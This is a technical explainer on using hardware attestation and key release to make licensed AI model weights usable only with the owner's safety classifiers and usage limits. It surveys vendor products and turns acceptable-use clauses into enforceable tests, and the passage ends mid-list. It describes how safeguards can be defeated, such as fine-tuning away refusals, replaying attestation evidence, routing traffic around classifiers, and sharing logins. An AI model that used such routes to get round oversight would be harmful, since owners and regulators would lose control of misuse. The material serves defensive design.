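# Requiring Safety Classifiers and Usage Controls When Model Weights Are Licensed to Other Operators

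## How attested key release can make safeguards a condition of using a model

An AI model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most companies that build the strongest models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Some also license the weights to other operators, such as a partner cloud that resells the model, a bank with its own servers, or a government that wants the model in a national data centre. With attested key release, the model owner encrypts the weights before shipping them to an operator, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose hardware has proved which software it is running. If the owner approves only software that contains its safety classifiers and usage limits, the operator must run those safeguards to use the model.

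Engineers developed attested key release mainly to prevent theft. Enforcing rules about how people use a model is harder, because attestation verifies which software is running rather than what people do with it.

### Why bare weights arrive without their safeguards

A company that hosts its own model protects it in two ways. Training makes the model tend to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the weights. The company also runs separate software that limits how much each customer can ask, checks who the customer is, and screens prompts and answers with a safety classifier. The classifier is a separate model or rule set that labels prompts and answers so that the service can block prohibited ones. None of this software is in the weights file, so if the file is copied to another machine, the trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with it, and a person who holds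 the file can train those away.

OpenAI, for example, openly released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as a 60.8 GiB file that runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass their refusals, and OpenAI would then have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. Some developers would also have to build extra safeguards to replicate the protections of OpenAI's own service.

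OpenAI had tested the risk of losing the safeguards by fine-tuning a copy of gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. Its safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk. If a model does cross such a threshold, its owner cannot offer that reassurance, and the case that the model is safe to offer depends much more on the software around it. Owners also have reason to want the safeguards kept because their name is usually on the product and their acceptable-use terms mean little if nobody applies them.

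A contract can require the operator to rebuild the safeguards, but Pogorelec (2026) observes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the builder has no technical way to enforce the contract once the weights leave its data centre. The problem is growing because more customers now insist on running frontier models on infrastructure they control. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Google's Gemini 3.0 on customers' own Dell servers, with hardware protection for the model, and said that SpaceXAI's models would follow.

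In a hypothetical case, a national cloud operator runs 20 copies of a licensed model and serves 2 million requests a day, about 100,000 per copy. Its government wants the machines inside the country and under national law. The model owner, a foreign company, wants its classifier to check every request.

### Three parties who do not trust one another

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is the design paper that best sets out the interests at stake. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company since renamed Irregular. The paper distinguishes three parties. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and wants to keep both the weights and the model's architecture secret from everyone else. The data owner is the customer or user whose prompts and outputs pass through the service, and wants to keep them secret. The operator runs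 the machines and wants to be able to assure the other two that it can see neither the weights nor the data. In the security design, each party treats the others as possible attackers.

Operators, for their part, worry that the package they agree to run may contain malicious code that attacks the host, a concern raised in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. A national operator that accepts sealed software from a foreign company has good reason to take this seriously.

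Data owners may also want to keep their data secret from the model owner. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes a service in which the AI company Cohere blocks its own access to customers' data. A model owner in that position cannot check prompts for misuse on its own machines, so any classifier that reads them has to run on the operator's machines, behind the same protection as the model.

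In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say the model owner must be able to confirm that it authorised the workload decrypting the weights, and to audit the path the weights take inside that workload. This requirement is meant to stop programs from copying the weights out, but it can also enforce safeguards, because an owner who decides which workloads to authorise can refuse any that lacks a classifier. An operator who never holds readable weights cannot load them into different software instead.

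Owners of dangerous models may need the same hardware anyway to protect the weights from theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of protection against theft and strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for the top two.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on disk or a message on the network, but the data normally has to be decrypted before the processor can use it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for running large models.

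The practical answer is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory even the operator's administrators and operating system should not be able to read or change. A TEE can enclose a single program or a whole virtual machine. Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have their own confidential mode, and the TEE in the main processor (CPU) encrypts data before sending it to them. Intel recommends checking both chips together, because trust in the GPU's protected environment depends on the CPU's TEE.

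Besides isolation, a model owner in another country needs to know what is running inside the TEE. The first step is a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. A hash function turns any file into a short fixed-length string, and in practice nobody can find a second file that gives the same string. Changing one line of the classifier's code therefore changes the measurement.

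As the machine starts, each layer of code must measure the next before running it, since software that is already running could interfere with its own measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the system's core before starting it. The core can then measure an application in the same way. No earlier layer measures the first one, so trust in it comes from the manufacturer.

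Attestation is the statement, signed by the hardware, that reports these measurements to someone elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and one of the uses they had in mind was releasing the key to an encrypted machine learning model. They divide the work among several roles, which fit the national cloud like this:

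| Role | What the role involves | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | Each server that runs a copy of the model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign | The makers of the CPU and GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The model owner, or whoever builds the approved software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | An attestation service |
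| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The key broker |

The key broker is the service that holds the key to the weights, or controls access to it. It follows a release policy, which is a signed list of approved measurements and other conditions. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and a broker often does the verification itself.

### One key release, step by step

Before shipping anything, the model owner builds the serving stack (all the software between an incoming request and the returned answer) with the classifier inside it. The owner then records the stack's measurement, encrypts the weights and signs a release policy that lists the measurement. The steps that follow combine the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

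1. The encrypted weights and the serving stack arrive at the national cloud. The operator can keep the weights on ordinary storage, because they are useless without the key. (A thief could still take a copy and hope to get the key later.)
2. The operator starts the stack inside a TEE, and the layers measure one another as they load. The model cannot answer anything yet.
3. The stack contacts the key broker. The broker replies with a fresh challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
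4. The stack creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private, and the private one never leaves the TEE. The stack then gathers signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU. This evidence ties together the challenge, the measurements and the new public key.
5. The verifier checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that no relevant certificate has been revoked, that the challenge is the one just sent, and that the measurements match the approved ones. Unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature also counts as a failure. If any check fails, the broker withholds the key.
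6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the stack's public key. Engineers call this sealing the key to that TEE, since only the TEE holds the private key that can open it.
7. The stack decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The national cloud goes through this 20 times, once for each copy of the model, and again whenever a copy restarts.

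The fresh challenge in step 3 prevents the operator from recording good evidence, removing the classifier and then sending the old evidence again. The sealing in step 6 protects against an operator who runs an approved stack alongside one without the classifier and uses the approved stack's evidence to request a key for the other. The operator still receives the sealed key, but the stack without the classifier cannot open it.

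The security company OPAQUE has published an open specification for attested key release, the Weight Custody Manifest. For the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's chief platform officer tested a case very close to that of an operator who deletes the classifier and then requests the key. A request with the approved measurement obtained the key. A second request, with a measurement representing a modified serving stack, failed because that measurement was not on the accepted list.

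The test used made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so it checked the decision rule but not the hardware. OPAQUE also told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The 91 checks in the public test suite skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. An outsider can therefore confirm the logic on a laptop, but anyone planning a deployment still has to test the actual hardware.

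All of this assumes that the operator cannot change the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone with permission to edit the key service's access rules can in effect decrypt the weights.

### What a successful release proves

A successful release shows only that, when the evidence was gathered, a TEE on genuine hardware had loaded software with an approved measurement, and that the key went to that TEE alone. Even this depends on nobody having extracted a signing key from a chip, which researchers have shown to be possible with physical access to some hardware. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and that the values it signs may date from when it started up.

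Releasing the key does not show that the approved software works well. A measurement identifies a particular set of files, so a classifier that misses half of all prohibited requests can be measured and approved as easily as one that misses very few. A stack that routes some traffic around an excellent classifier can also be measured and approved. The Agentic AI Foundation article makes the same point about leaks: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the TEE or an application that logs users' data.

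Someone therefore has to examine the software before its measurement goes on the approved list, and the parties will not trust one another to do it. If the model owner builds the stack alone, the operator and the data owner cannot rule out a hidden function that reveals the data. If the operator builds it, the model owner cannot rule out one that reveals the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties see the source code and using a reproducible build, which gives an identical result whoever runs it. Each party can then build the stack itself and compare its copy with the one in use.

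A safety classifier makes this audit more delicate because the model owner chose it and it reads every prompt. The national operator will want to know whether it sends any data back to the owner. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack for its own service so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Users can also run a check through mutual attestation, which Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes. The model provider verifies the TEE before releasing the key, and the user verifies it before sending any data.

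The key release also does not show that anyone's use of the model is permitted. The broker decides whether to release the key before the first prompt arrives. In the example, it makes 20 such decisions when the service starts, and the 20 copies then answer 2 million requests a day based on those decisions. A hospital with a valid licence and a customer whom the licence excludes would both reach the same approved software. If the licence forbids something, either a component inside the measured stack has to recognise it when the request comes in, or people have to deal with it by other means, such as an audit or a lawsuit.

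## Establish who controls the machines, the keys and the network

A model owner can require an operator to run the latest safety classifier, but if the operator's staff install the updates and the site has no outside connection, the owner will not know whether they did. Anyone designing or judging one of these deployments should therefore first write down who controls the machines, the keys and the network, because that determines which safeguards the owner can enforce and which it can only request.

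The most important things to establish are who has physical access to the machines, who runs the key broker and the update channel, and who receives the logs. Some attacks on a TEE require physical access, and anyone who has it can also unplug the network cable. Whoever runs the key broker controls whether a copy of the model can start. New classifiers and security fixes arrive through the update channel, so its operator can delay them. Whoever receives the logs is most likely to notice misuse.

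NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, part of a reference architecture for running protected models on customers' premises, divides control of the machines, keys and network among several organisations. The model provider operates the attestation verifier and the key-release service, or contracts a "delegated authority" to do so. The platform operator runs the hardware, firmware, networking, storage and monitoring. The data owner controls what data enters the service, where the outputs go, and what anyone may log or keep. The model provider therefore decides whether the model runs, but other organisations control almost everything about the environment it runs in. The data owner may also be entitled to stop the provider from seeing how people use the model.

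### Four arrangements

The table shows how control usually falls in four common arrangements. Individual contracts differ, so it is a starting point for questions.

| Arrangement | Physical access | Key broker | Update channel | Logs | What the owner can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner serves the model inside a partner cloud | Partner cloud | Owner | Owner installs updates directly | Owner, within the limits agreed with customers | One customer's access, an old version or the whole service, almost at once |
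| The partner cloud serves the model | Partner cloud | Owner, if they use attested key release. Otherwise the partner may hold readable weights | Partner installs what the owner sends | Partner, which shares what the contract requires | Future key releases. If the partner has readable weights, only its legal permission |
| The customer runs the model on site with a connection | Customer | Owner, over the network | Owner, over the network, or customer | Customer, with some figures going to the owner | Permission to keep running, if the stack must renew it |
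| A sovereign site runs the model with no connection | The state or an operator it approves | Someone on the site | Site staff, from physical media | Stay on the site unless the operator hands them over | Future versions and renewals, but nothing remotely |

The entries in the last column are modest because the broker releases a key only when a copy of the model starts, so the owner can't stop copies that are already running by refusing to release more keys. To stop those, the owner needs a stack that shuts down unless its permission to run is regularly renewed, which requires either a connection or an expiry date set in advance.

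The column for physical access hardly changes, because someone other than the owner has the machines in every arrangement. From the top of the table to the bottom, the owner loses its connection to those machines, and with it the ability to see what is happening on them and to reverse its earlier decisions.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google sells both on-site arrangements through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software in other organisations' buildings. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a connected version, which runs on the customer's own hardware while Google manages the software, and an air-gapped version, which has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google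 Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* reported that the early customers included three Singapore government agencies, so there is already precedent for a national deployment of a foreign company's closed model.

The connected version comes closest to the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposed. The customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, built exactly as Google specifies, and gives Google the server's identifying details when ordering the model. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, and Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection so that remote attestation can continue. If this "heartbeat" between the server and Google stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines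 shut down until it returns.

The heartbeat gives Google strong control over a machine it does not own. A customer who unplugs the network cable to escape a suspension would lose the model half an hour later. But a long internet fault, or a fault in Google's attestation service, also stops the model for a customer who has done nothing wrong. A government that wants its own data centre because it fears being cut off from a foreign supplier will dislike this dependence, but any design that gives the model's owner a remote off switch creates it.

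Google's account of the heartbeat does not make clear which software performs the shutdown. A timer inside the TEE would be hard for the customer to interfere with, while a command from management software outside the TEE might be easier to block. The account also does not explain how the server obtains the key to the weights, so an outsider cannot tell whether Google uses attested key release in the strict sense or only attestation.

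Google or the customer could learn a good deal from the logs about how much people use the model. Google Cloud keeps logging permanently on and exports figures for successful requests, unique users, input and output tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), response times and GPU temperature. None of the listed figures counts blocked prompts or filter decisions. Someone could see from these figures that use had doubled overnight, but not that a customer had started writing malware.

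Google's technical pages on how this version works, how to call it and what it logs do not document a safety classifier. The stated purpose of the confidential virtual machines and attestation is secrecy. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says they protect "model weights and prompt data in use", and NVIDIA's Kumar, in *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, likewise presents confidential computing as protection for prompts and fine-tuning data. The sample requests in Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* contain the model's name, the customer's instructions and the user's text, image, PDF, audio or video, but no safety setting. A filter that is always on would not need a setting, so one may well exist. A buyer or regulator who has to know will need to ask Google whether there is a filter and, if so, whether it is part of the software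 that attestation checks.

Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud does have some usage controls. When the connected version entered public preview in September 2025, the credentials that customers' software used to reach the model expired after 14 days (*Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes*, 2025). Customers can issue themselves new credentials, so the expiry limits the damage from a stolen credential rather than the length of the licence. That release supported accounts for software but not the identity of individual users, so a licence term that barred particular people would also have had to rely on the customer's own login system. Sambi describes a newer gateway with quotas and a log of every request, but presents the quotas as a way to give a customer's most important applications enough capacity. Those quotas could enforce a licence limit only if the customer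 could not change them.

### When Google cannot reach the machine

The air-gapped version needs no link to Google or the public internet. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", so it cannot send Google a heartbeat. Billing also happens inside the site, so Google Cloud warns customers that their consumption does not appear in its online console.

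The model owner therefore relies on the contract for much of its control. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the customer must install each new release within 30 days of being notified, unless it has bought a version that Google operates. The model owner's staff can therefore run a site that has no outside connection, and enforcing a safeguard there is very different from enforcing one at an offline site run entirely by a ministry.

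To protect the model from theft, the terms allow only "Designated Persons" with a legitimate need to have access to Google's models. The customer must keep the machines and storage media in secured rooms, escort visitors, track who has custody of the equipment and report breaches promptly. These duties refer to staff who can copy, download or modify the software and models. Covering such staff would be sensible even if the files were encrypted, so the wording does not show whether the customer's staff could read the weights.

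The model also comes with rules about use, which the customer promises to follow. The terms incorporate Google's Prohibited Use Policy, ban clinical use of the generative services and forbid putting them in a website or application likely to attract people under 18. Google may suspend the generative services immediately if it suspects a breach of the age rule. In practice, Google cannot see consumption at the customer's site or contact the machine, so it would have to find other grounds for suspicion and then persuade the customer to switch the machine off. A built-in expiry date could switch it off without the customer's help. When the subscription ends, the terms require the customer to stop using the software and delete all copies.

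The terms also let customers fine-tune Google's models on their own data where the service supports it, and only the customer may access and use the result. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally, and Google would have no right to inspect the altered model to check. A classifier outside the weights would still work, provided the customer could not remove it. Google Cloud's public *Generative AI overview* for the air-gapped version lists what the models can do but does not mention such a classifier.

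### Partner clouds

Using a partner cloud makes it harder to establish who controls what, because it involves another company. In April 2026 Cirrascale, which rents out AI computing, announced that customers could run Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud inside Cirrascale's data centres, either connected or air-gapped (Cirrascale, 2026). Cirrascale provides the hardware configuration, tunes performance, manages scaling and offers support. Google owns the model, and the customer owns the data.

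Cirrascale tells customers on its product page that they get the model "on your own infrastructure" and also that it runs "inside Cirrascale infrastructure". Both may be fair descriptions of a private set of machines in a rented room, but they differ on who can open the server cabinet. Neither the announcement nor the product page mentions a content filter or explains who would run a key broker or receive the logs. Google's air-gapped terms may settle part of this, because they transfer the customer's duties to an authorised partner or reseller. The reseller then has to install the updates and guard the machines, even though someone else sends the prompts.

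The largest clouds also resell closed models that other companies own, as Amazon Bedrock does with Anthropic's Claude. A customer may not be able to tell an owner-run model from a partner-run one, since either can appear in the same catalogue and on the same bill. A reviewer learns more by asking whose staff can deploy a new version of the serving stack, whose account holds the weights, who sees the prompts that the classifier flags, and who can turn the classifier off for a favoured customer. If the answer each time is the cloud, the owner's safeguards depend on its agreement with the cloud. Attested key release could prevent the cloud from changing some of those safeguards, but a reviewer should not assume that a cloud uses it for a particular model merely because the cloud also sells confidential computing.

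### Microsoft's disconnected products

Microsoft's sovereign products are designed for customers who want to be in control. Azure Local runs Microsoft's cloud software on a customer's premises, and Foundry Local adds software for serving AI models there, including at sites with no connection. Customers can choose a model from Microsoft's catalogue or bring their own, provided it is supported.

Microsoft's *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026), published on 20 October, lists "configurable AI guardrails" among the features in preview. These apply safety and compliance controls to local models, and the customer chooses which guardrail model to use based on its security needs and spare computing power. This is the plainest mention of something like a safety classifier in the technical descriptions of the Google, Cirrascale and Microsoft products. Letting the customer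 choose suits a bank that wants to stop its staff from getting bad answers. It does not suit a model owner who worries about what the bank's staff might ask for, because an operator could pick the weakest guardrail on offer.

The access controls are similar. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* explains that Foundry Local checks that callers have a valid key or login. It can also test a deployed model and score its answers, but it stores the scores on the customer's own machines, so the model's owner would need a separate agreement to see them.

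In December, InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) reported that Foundry Local and confidential virtual machines had both become generally available on Azure Local. This does not mean that models served by Foundry Local run inside confidential machines, or that a key broker checks for a guardrail before releasing a key. InfoQ also listed a preview feature for moving a site from connected to disconnected operation. This matters to model owners because it could move a deployment from one row of the table to another after the contract is signed. The owner would be wise to treat such a move as a new deployment that needs a new key release.

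Sovereign customers also want protection from the vendor. Microsoft's October tools give customers more control over encryption keys (Singal, 2026, *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*), and a partner in the EU is to oversee access by Microsoft's engineers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). Local installation may still leave customers exposed to US law (Ducellier, 2026, *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*). A model owner should check exactly which keys the customer would control. A customer who holds the keys to its own data does the owner no harm, but one who holds the key to the weights could.

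### The national cloud, connected and offline

The hypothetical national cloud operator could use either on-site arrangement. In both, it owns the servers and employs everyone with physical access to them, and the model owner has no staff in the building. The operator handles 2 million requests a day, or about 23 a second on average, from ministries, hospitals and companies.

In the connected version, the owner runs the key broker in its own country. New classifiers arrive over the network, and the owner receives counts of requests but not the prompts. Each copy must keep renewing its permission to run. If a copy can run for 30 minutes without renewal, as in Google's connected product, the 20 copies could answer about 42,000 more requests after the owner withdraws permission. An accidental break in the connection would also stop the whole national service after about the same number of requests.

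In the offline version, updates arrive on physical media, and the logs stay on site unless the operator agrees to share some. If the operator takes the full 30 days that Google's air-gapped terms allow for installing a release, the old classifier will screen 60 million requests before the new one replaces it.

The key broker also has to be inside the country, but the operator cannot run it, because the operator could then rewrite the release policy. In this example, a national security agency separate from the operator runs the broker, which accepts only release policies that the model owner has signed. This arrangement is a version of NVIDIA's delegated authority. It protects the owner against an operator who skips safeguards, but much less against the state, because the agency and the operator answer to the same government. That government could order them to work together and could give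 its own engineers as much time with the hardware as they need.

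## Sort the use terms into those a machine can check and those it cannot

Once an owner knows who controls the machines, it has to decide what those machines should check. It can start with the acceptable-use terms, but those were written for people to read. A ban on surveillance, for example, does not specify what the serving stack should test when a request arrives.

This section sorts the clauses by what someone would have to know to enforce them, using examples from three current documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including customers who use them through a partner cloud or a reseller. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. NVIDIA (2025) wrote its *Open Model License Agreement* for weights that people download and run themselves.

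Anthropic may agree with some government customers on use restrictions that differ from its public policy if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The parties to a national deployment should therefore sort the clauses in their own contract rather than those in the public policy.

### Four kinds of fact

| What someone has to know | Examples | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the software | The stack contains a named classifier version | Yes, at key release |
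| Facts about the request | Content, size, rate | Yes, while the model runs, although content calls for a judgement |
| Facts about the user | Identity, country, sector | While the model runs, but only with outside information |
| Facts about purpose and later conduct | Surveillance, weapons use, resale of outputs | Mostly not. A machine can at best pick out suspicious patterns |

Attested key release works best for clauses that name specific software. Under NVIDIA's licence, users lose their rights if they disable or weaken a guardrail in the model without "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". An earlier NVIDIA text ended those rights after any bypass, with no exception for a replacement. A key broker could have enforced that rule almost literally by accepting only the measurement of the original software. The newer rule is fairer to an operator who has a better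 classifier, but somebody has to judge whether two classifiers are substantially similar, because their hashes will differ completely whether or not they behave alike.

Clauses about requests need a check that runs on every request. The stack can test size and rate exactly because they are numbers, but it can only estimate whether content breaks a rule. For instance, Anthropic bans sexually explicit material, and a classifier can score an answer for it, but some scores will be wrong. Anthropic warns users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its policy.

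Nothing in a prompt proves who typed it. To enforce a clause about users, the stack needs a credential from outside the TEE, and in the national cloud the operator's own login system would normally issue it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty controls on running models. Access licensing, output filtering, geographic limits and rate limits all rested on technology already in commercial use, but none of the twenty was rated adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself. These are one researcher's ratings, and a second rater checked only seven. Still, a state's operator could defeat a customer list by giving an excluded agency the login of an approved one.

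Purpose is even harder to check, because even a perfect login system would not reveal it. Suppose a bank gives the model a customer's login times and locations and asks where the customer usually spends the night. Anthropic permits this if the customer has agreed to fraud checks. But a bank employee could send the same request from the same account to find a former partner, which Anthropic forbids.

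Some clauses also depend on events after the model has answered. OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to train substitutes for its models, even if they obtained those outputs through ordinary use or testing. A customer could therefore break the terms later without sending another request. Anthropic requires certain machines that its models control to stop, or hold a safe state, when they lose their connection to its services, but a serving stack cannot check whether they do.

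On hosted services, model owners review many requests together for signs of a user's purpose. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud must let Google share their prompts and responses with Anthropic, which may be retained for up to 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, such reviews override any earlier promise not to retain a customer's data. This method would not work at an offline national site.

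### Six clauses turned into tests

The table shows how an engineer might turn six clauses into tests for the national cloud. The tests are illustrations, and the three companies do not prescribe them.

| Clause | Testable condition | When | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not disable a guardrail without a substantially similar one (NVIDIA) | The stack's measurement is on a list of builds with an approved guardrail | Key release | An equally good guardrail fails until someone approves it. Nobody asks whether the guardrail suits the operator's use |
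| Do not generate sexually explicit content (Anthropic) | The classifier scores the answer below a set threshold | Each answer | The threshold replaces the policy's definition. A borderline novel or health leaflet passes or fails on its score |
| Do not give access in breach of the supported-regions policy (Anthropic) | The account's registered country is on a signed list, and the request comes from a network there | Each request | A person abroad can connect through a local machine, or have a colleague forward the answers |
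| Do not use the model for national security, law enforcement or intelligence without approval (OpenAI) | Accounts of listed agencies carry a signed approval for a named project | Each request | The approval shows which agency is asking, but not that it is working on that project. An unlisted ministry could do intelligence work |
| Do not use outputs to train a substitute model (OpenAI) | No account exceeds a daily output limit or sends long runs of near-identical tasks | While the model runs | Permitted benchmarking looks much the same. A patient customer can stay under the limit |
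| Have a qualified person meaningfully review high-risk recommendations (Anthropic) | The service withholds the recommendation until a registered reviewer signs it | Before delivery | A signature shows that someone approved the text, but not that they read it |

Some of these tests are stricter than the clauses they check, and others are looser. The guardrail test would reject an operator that complies with NVIDIA's licence by installing an excellent classifier of its own. The test for police and intelligence work would pass an approved agency that had switched to an unapproved project, even though OpenAI limits each exception to a particular partner, use and set of conditions. The owner should record the difference beside each test, or its staff may take a passed test as proof that the customer obeyed the licence.

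Engineers can sometimes make a term easier to check by measuring something else. A reviewer who signs 400 recommendations in an hour spends nine seconds on each, so the service could reject signatures that arrive too quickly, though a reviewer could still wait a minute and sign without reading. Extra tests help less with the training clause. A customer who sends 50,000 exam questions overnight may be comparing models, which OpenAI allows, or collecting answers to train a rival model, and the requests could be identical in both cases.

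A clause that mixes several kinds of fact is worth splitting before anyone writes a test for it. In the national-security clause, the agency's identity can go on a signed list, but its use of the model needs a named, accountable official and records that an auditor can examine.

### The same request from two people

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules forbid exploiting a system's vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation, but allow security testing with the owner's consent. Suppose two customers of the national cloud describe the same hospital server and ask for a working exploit. The hospital has hired one to test its defences, while the other wants to steal patient records. The classifier receives the same text from both, and the thief can falsely claim to have the hospital's permission.

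Anthropic deals with this on its own service by checking people in advance. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes two categories of request that Anthropic blocks by default: work with little or no legitimate defensive use, such as writing ransomware, and work that defenders also need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Customers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have the second block adjusted, but not the first. Applicants are asked to give details of themselves and their organisation, describe their security work, and make a declaration about their security controls. For its newest models, Anthropic has divided the programme into three tiers of access.

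The programme makes the clause easier to apply by checking only who the applicant is and what work they say they do. The clause itself depends on whether the owner of a particular system agreed to a particular test, so a verified tester could still attack a system whose owner never agreed. The national cloud could also require a permission signed by the hospital, with the server's address and the dates of the test. But testers often need help with code that contains no address, and the stack would then have nothing to compare with the permission.

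Approval in such a programme does not automatically carry over when another operator runs the model. Google Cloud has a setting, `advanced_ai_enabled`, that can mark the use of certain Claude models as part of the programme and bring it under closer monitoring, but Google Cloud also states that it does not support the programme. The national cloud would need its own list of verified testers in a format the stack can read. The licence should also specify who verifies the testers, because a state operator may be lenient towards its own government's hackers.

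### Attesting behaviour as well as files

A hash can identify a program without showing that it follows a rule. Haldar, Chandra and Franz raised this problem in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), objecting that attestation leaves the remote party to take the vendor's word for how a program will behave. Lists of approved hashes can also grow quickly. If users can install any combination of ten patches, there are 1,024 possible versions, before counting different orders of installation.

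Haldar and colleagues accepted that such a list is manageable for a closed system such as a cash machine. A licensed serving stack is more like a cash machine than a personal computer, because one company can decide exactly what goes into it. But the drivers and firmware underneath it still need patches, which the operator may want to install before the owner has approved a new measurement.

Their alternative was a trusted virtual machine, meaning a program such as the Java runtime that runs other programs and can watch what they do. (The confidential virtual machines in Google's product isolate a whole operating system.) The remote party sends the virtual machine a small checking program and receives a signed result. In the prototype, the checker tested whether a file-sharing application announced the machine's real network address and whether a file it offered existed on that machine. Exchanging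 5,000 messages took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds with or without the checker, so these simple checks added no measurable delay.

A model owner could use the same idea by putting a small, measured program between the model and the network to block any answer that the classifier has not passed. The operator could then change its application without a new approval each time. However, both checks in the prototype compared a message with a fact that the machine already had, and the machine has no comparable fact about why the bank's employee wants a customer's address. The virtual machine and its libraries also still needed an ordinary signed hash, so the remote party had to trust whoever wrote and reviewed them.

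Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, made that need for trust explicit. They worried that a powerful company could use attestation to shut out competing software, even if it was just as secure. They proposed that a machine should prove a property, such as strict separation between programs, without revealing its exact configuration. One version of their method works like this:

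1. An evaluator whom both sides trust examines a configuration S₀ and decides that it provides a property P.
2. The evaluator signs a certificate that links S₀ to P.
3. The remote party asks the machine to prove P and sends a fresh random number.
4. The machine's security chip checks the evaluator's signature, confirms that the certificate is for P, and compares S₀ with the configuration it measured at startup.
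5. If everything matches, the chip signs P together with the random number. The remote party learns that the machine has the property, but not which software provides it.

This could suit a government that doesn't want a foreign company to know exactly which driver versions its data centre runs. Sadeghi and Stüble point out that such details make attacks easier. It would also give NVIDIA's phrase "substantially similar" a workable meaning, because an independent laboratory could test and certify the operator's guardrail. The operator could install a patched driver without losing access to the key if the laboratory certified the new configuration for the same property.

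The evaluator must first work out which properties a configuration provides. Sadeghi and Stüble thought this difficult, if not impossible, for a machine, so they gave the job to a trusted third party. If that party overlooks a way around the classifier, the hardware will attest to a property that the stack does not have. When someone finds the mistake, the evaluator has to withdraw the certificate. Short expiry dates would limit the damage, but Sadeghi and Stüble called this unsatisfying.

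Recent work on AI divides the work in the same way. *PAL*M* (2026) extends property attestation to large generative models, but the verifier still gets the expected values for a property from a trusted authority. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) adds proof that a particular operation ran and produced the reported output. Such proof could show that a classifier examined an answer, but not whether it judged the answer correctly.

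### Rules that apply during use

The 2004 work on attestation was mostly about what software does. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, asked when a system should decide whether someone may use a digital object, and what it should take into account. Older access controls usually checked a person's rights once, at the start. Park and Sandhu added checks that continue during use and three kinds of requirement:

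- Authorisations depend on attributes of the user and the object. A customer's sector and a model's licence class would both count.
- Obligations are things the user must do before or during use. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* supplies a modern example: a customer must accept extra logging and safety review before it can use certain models.
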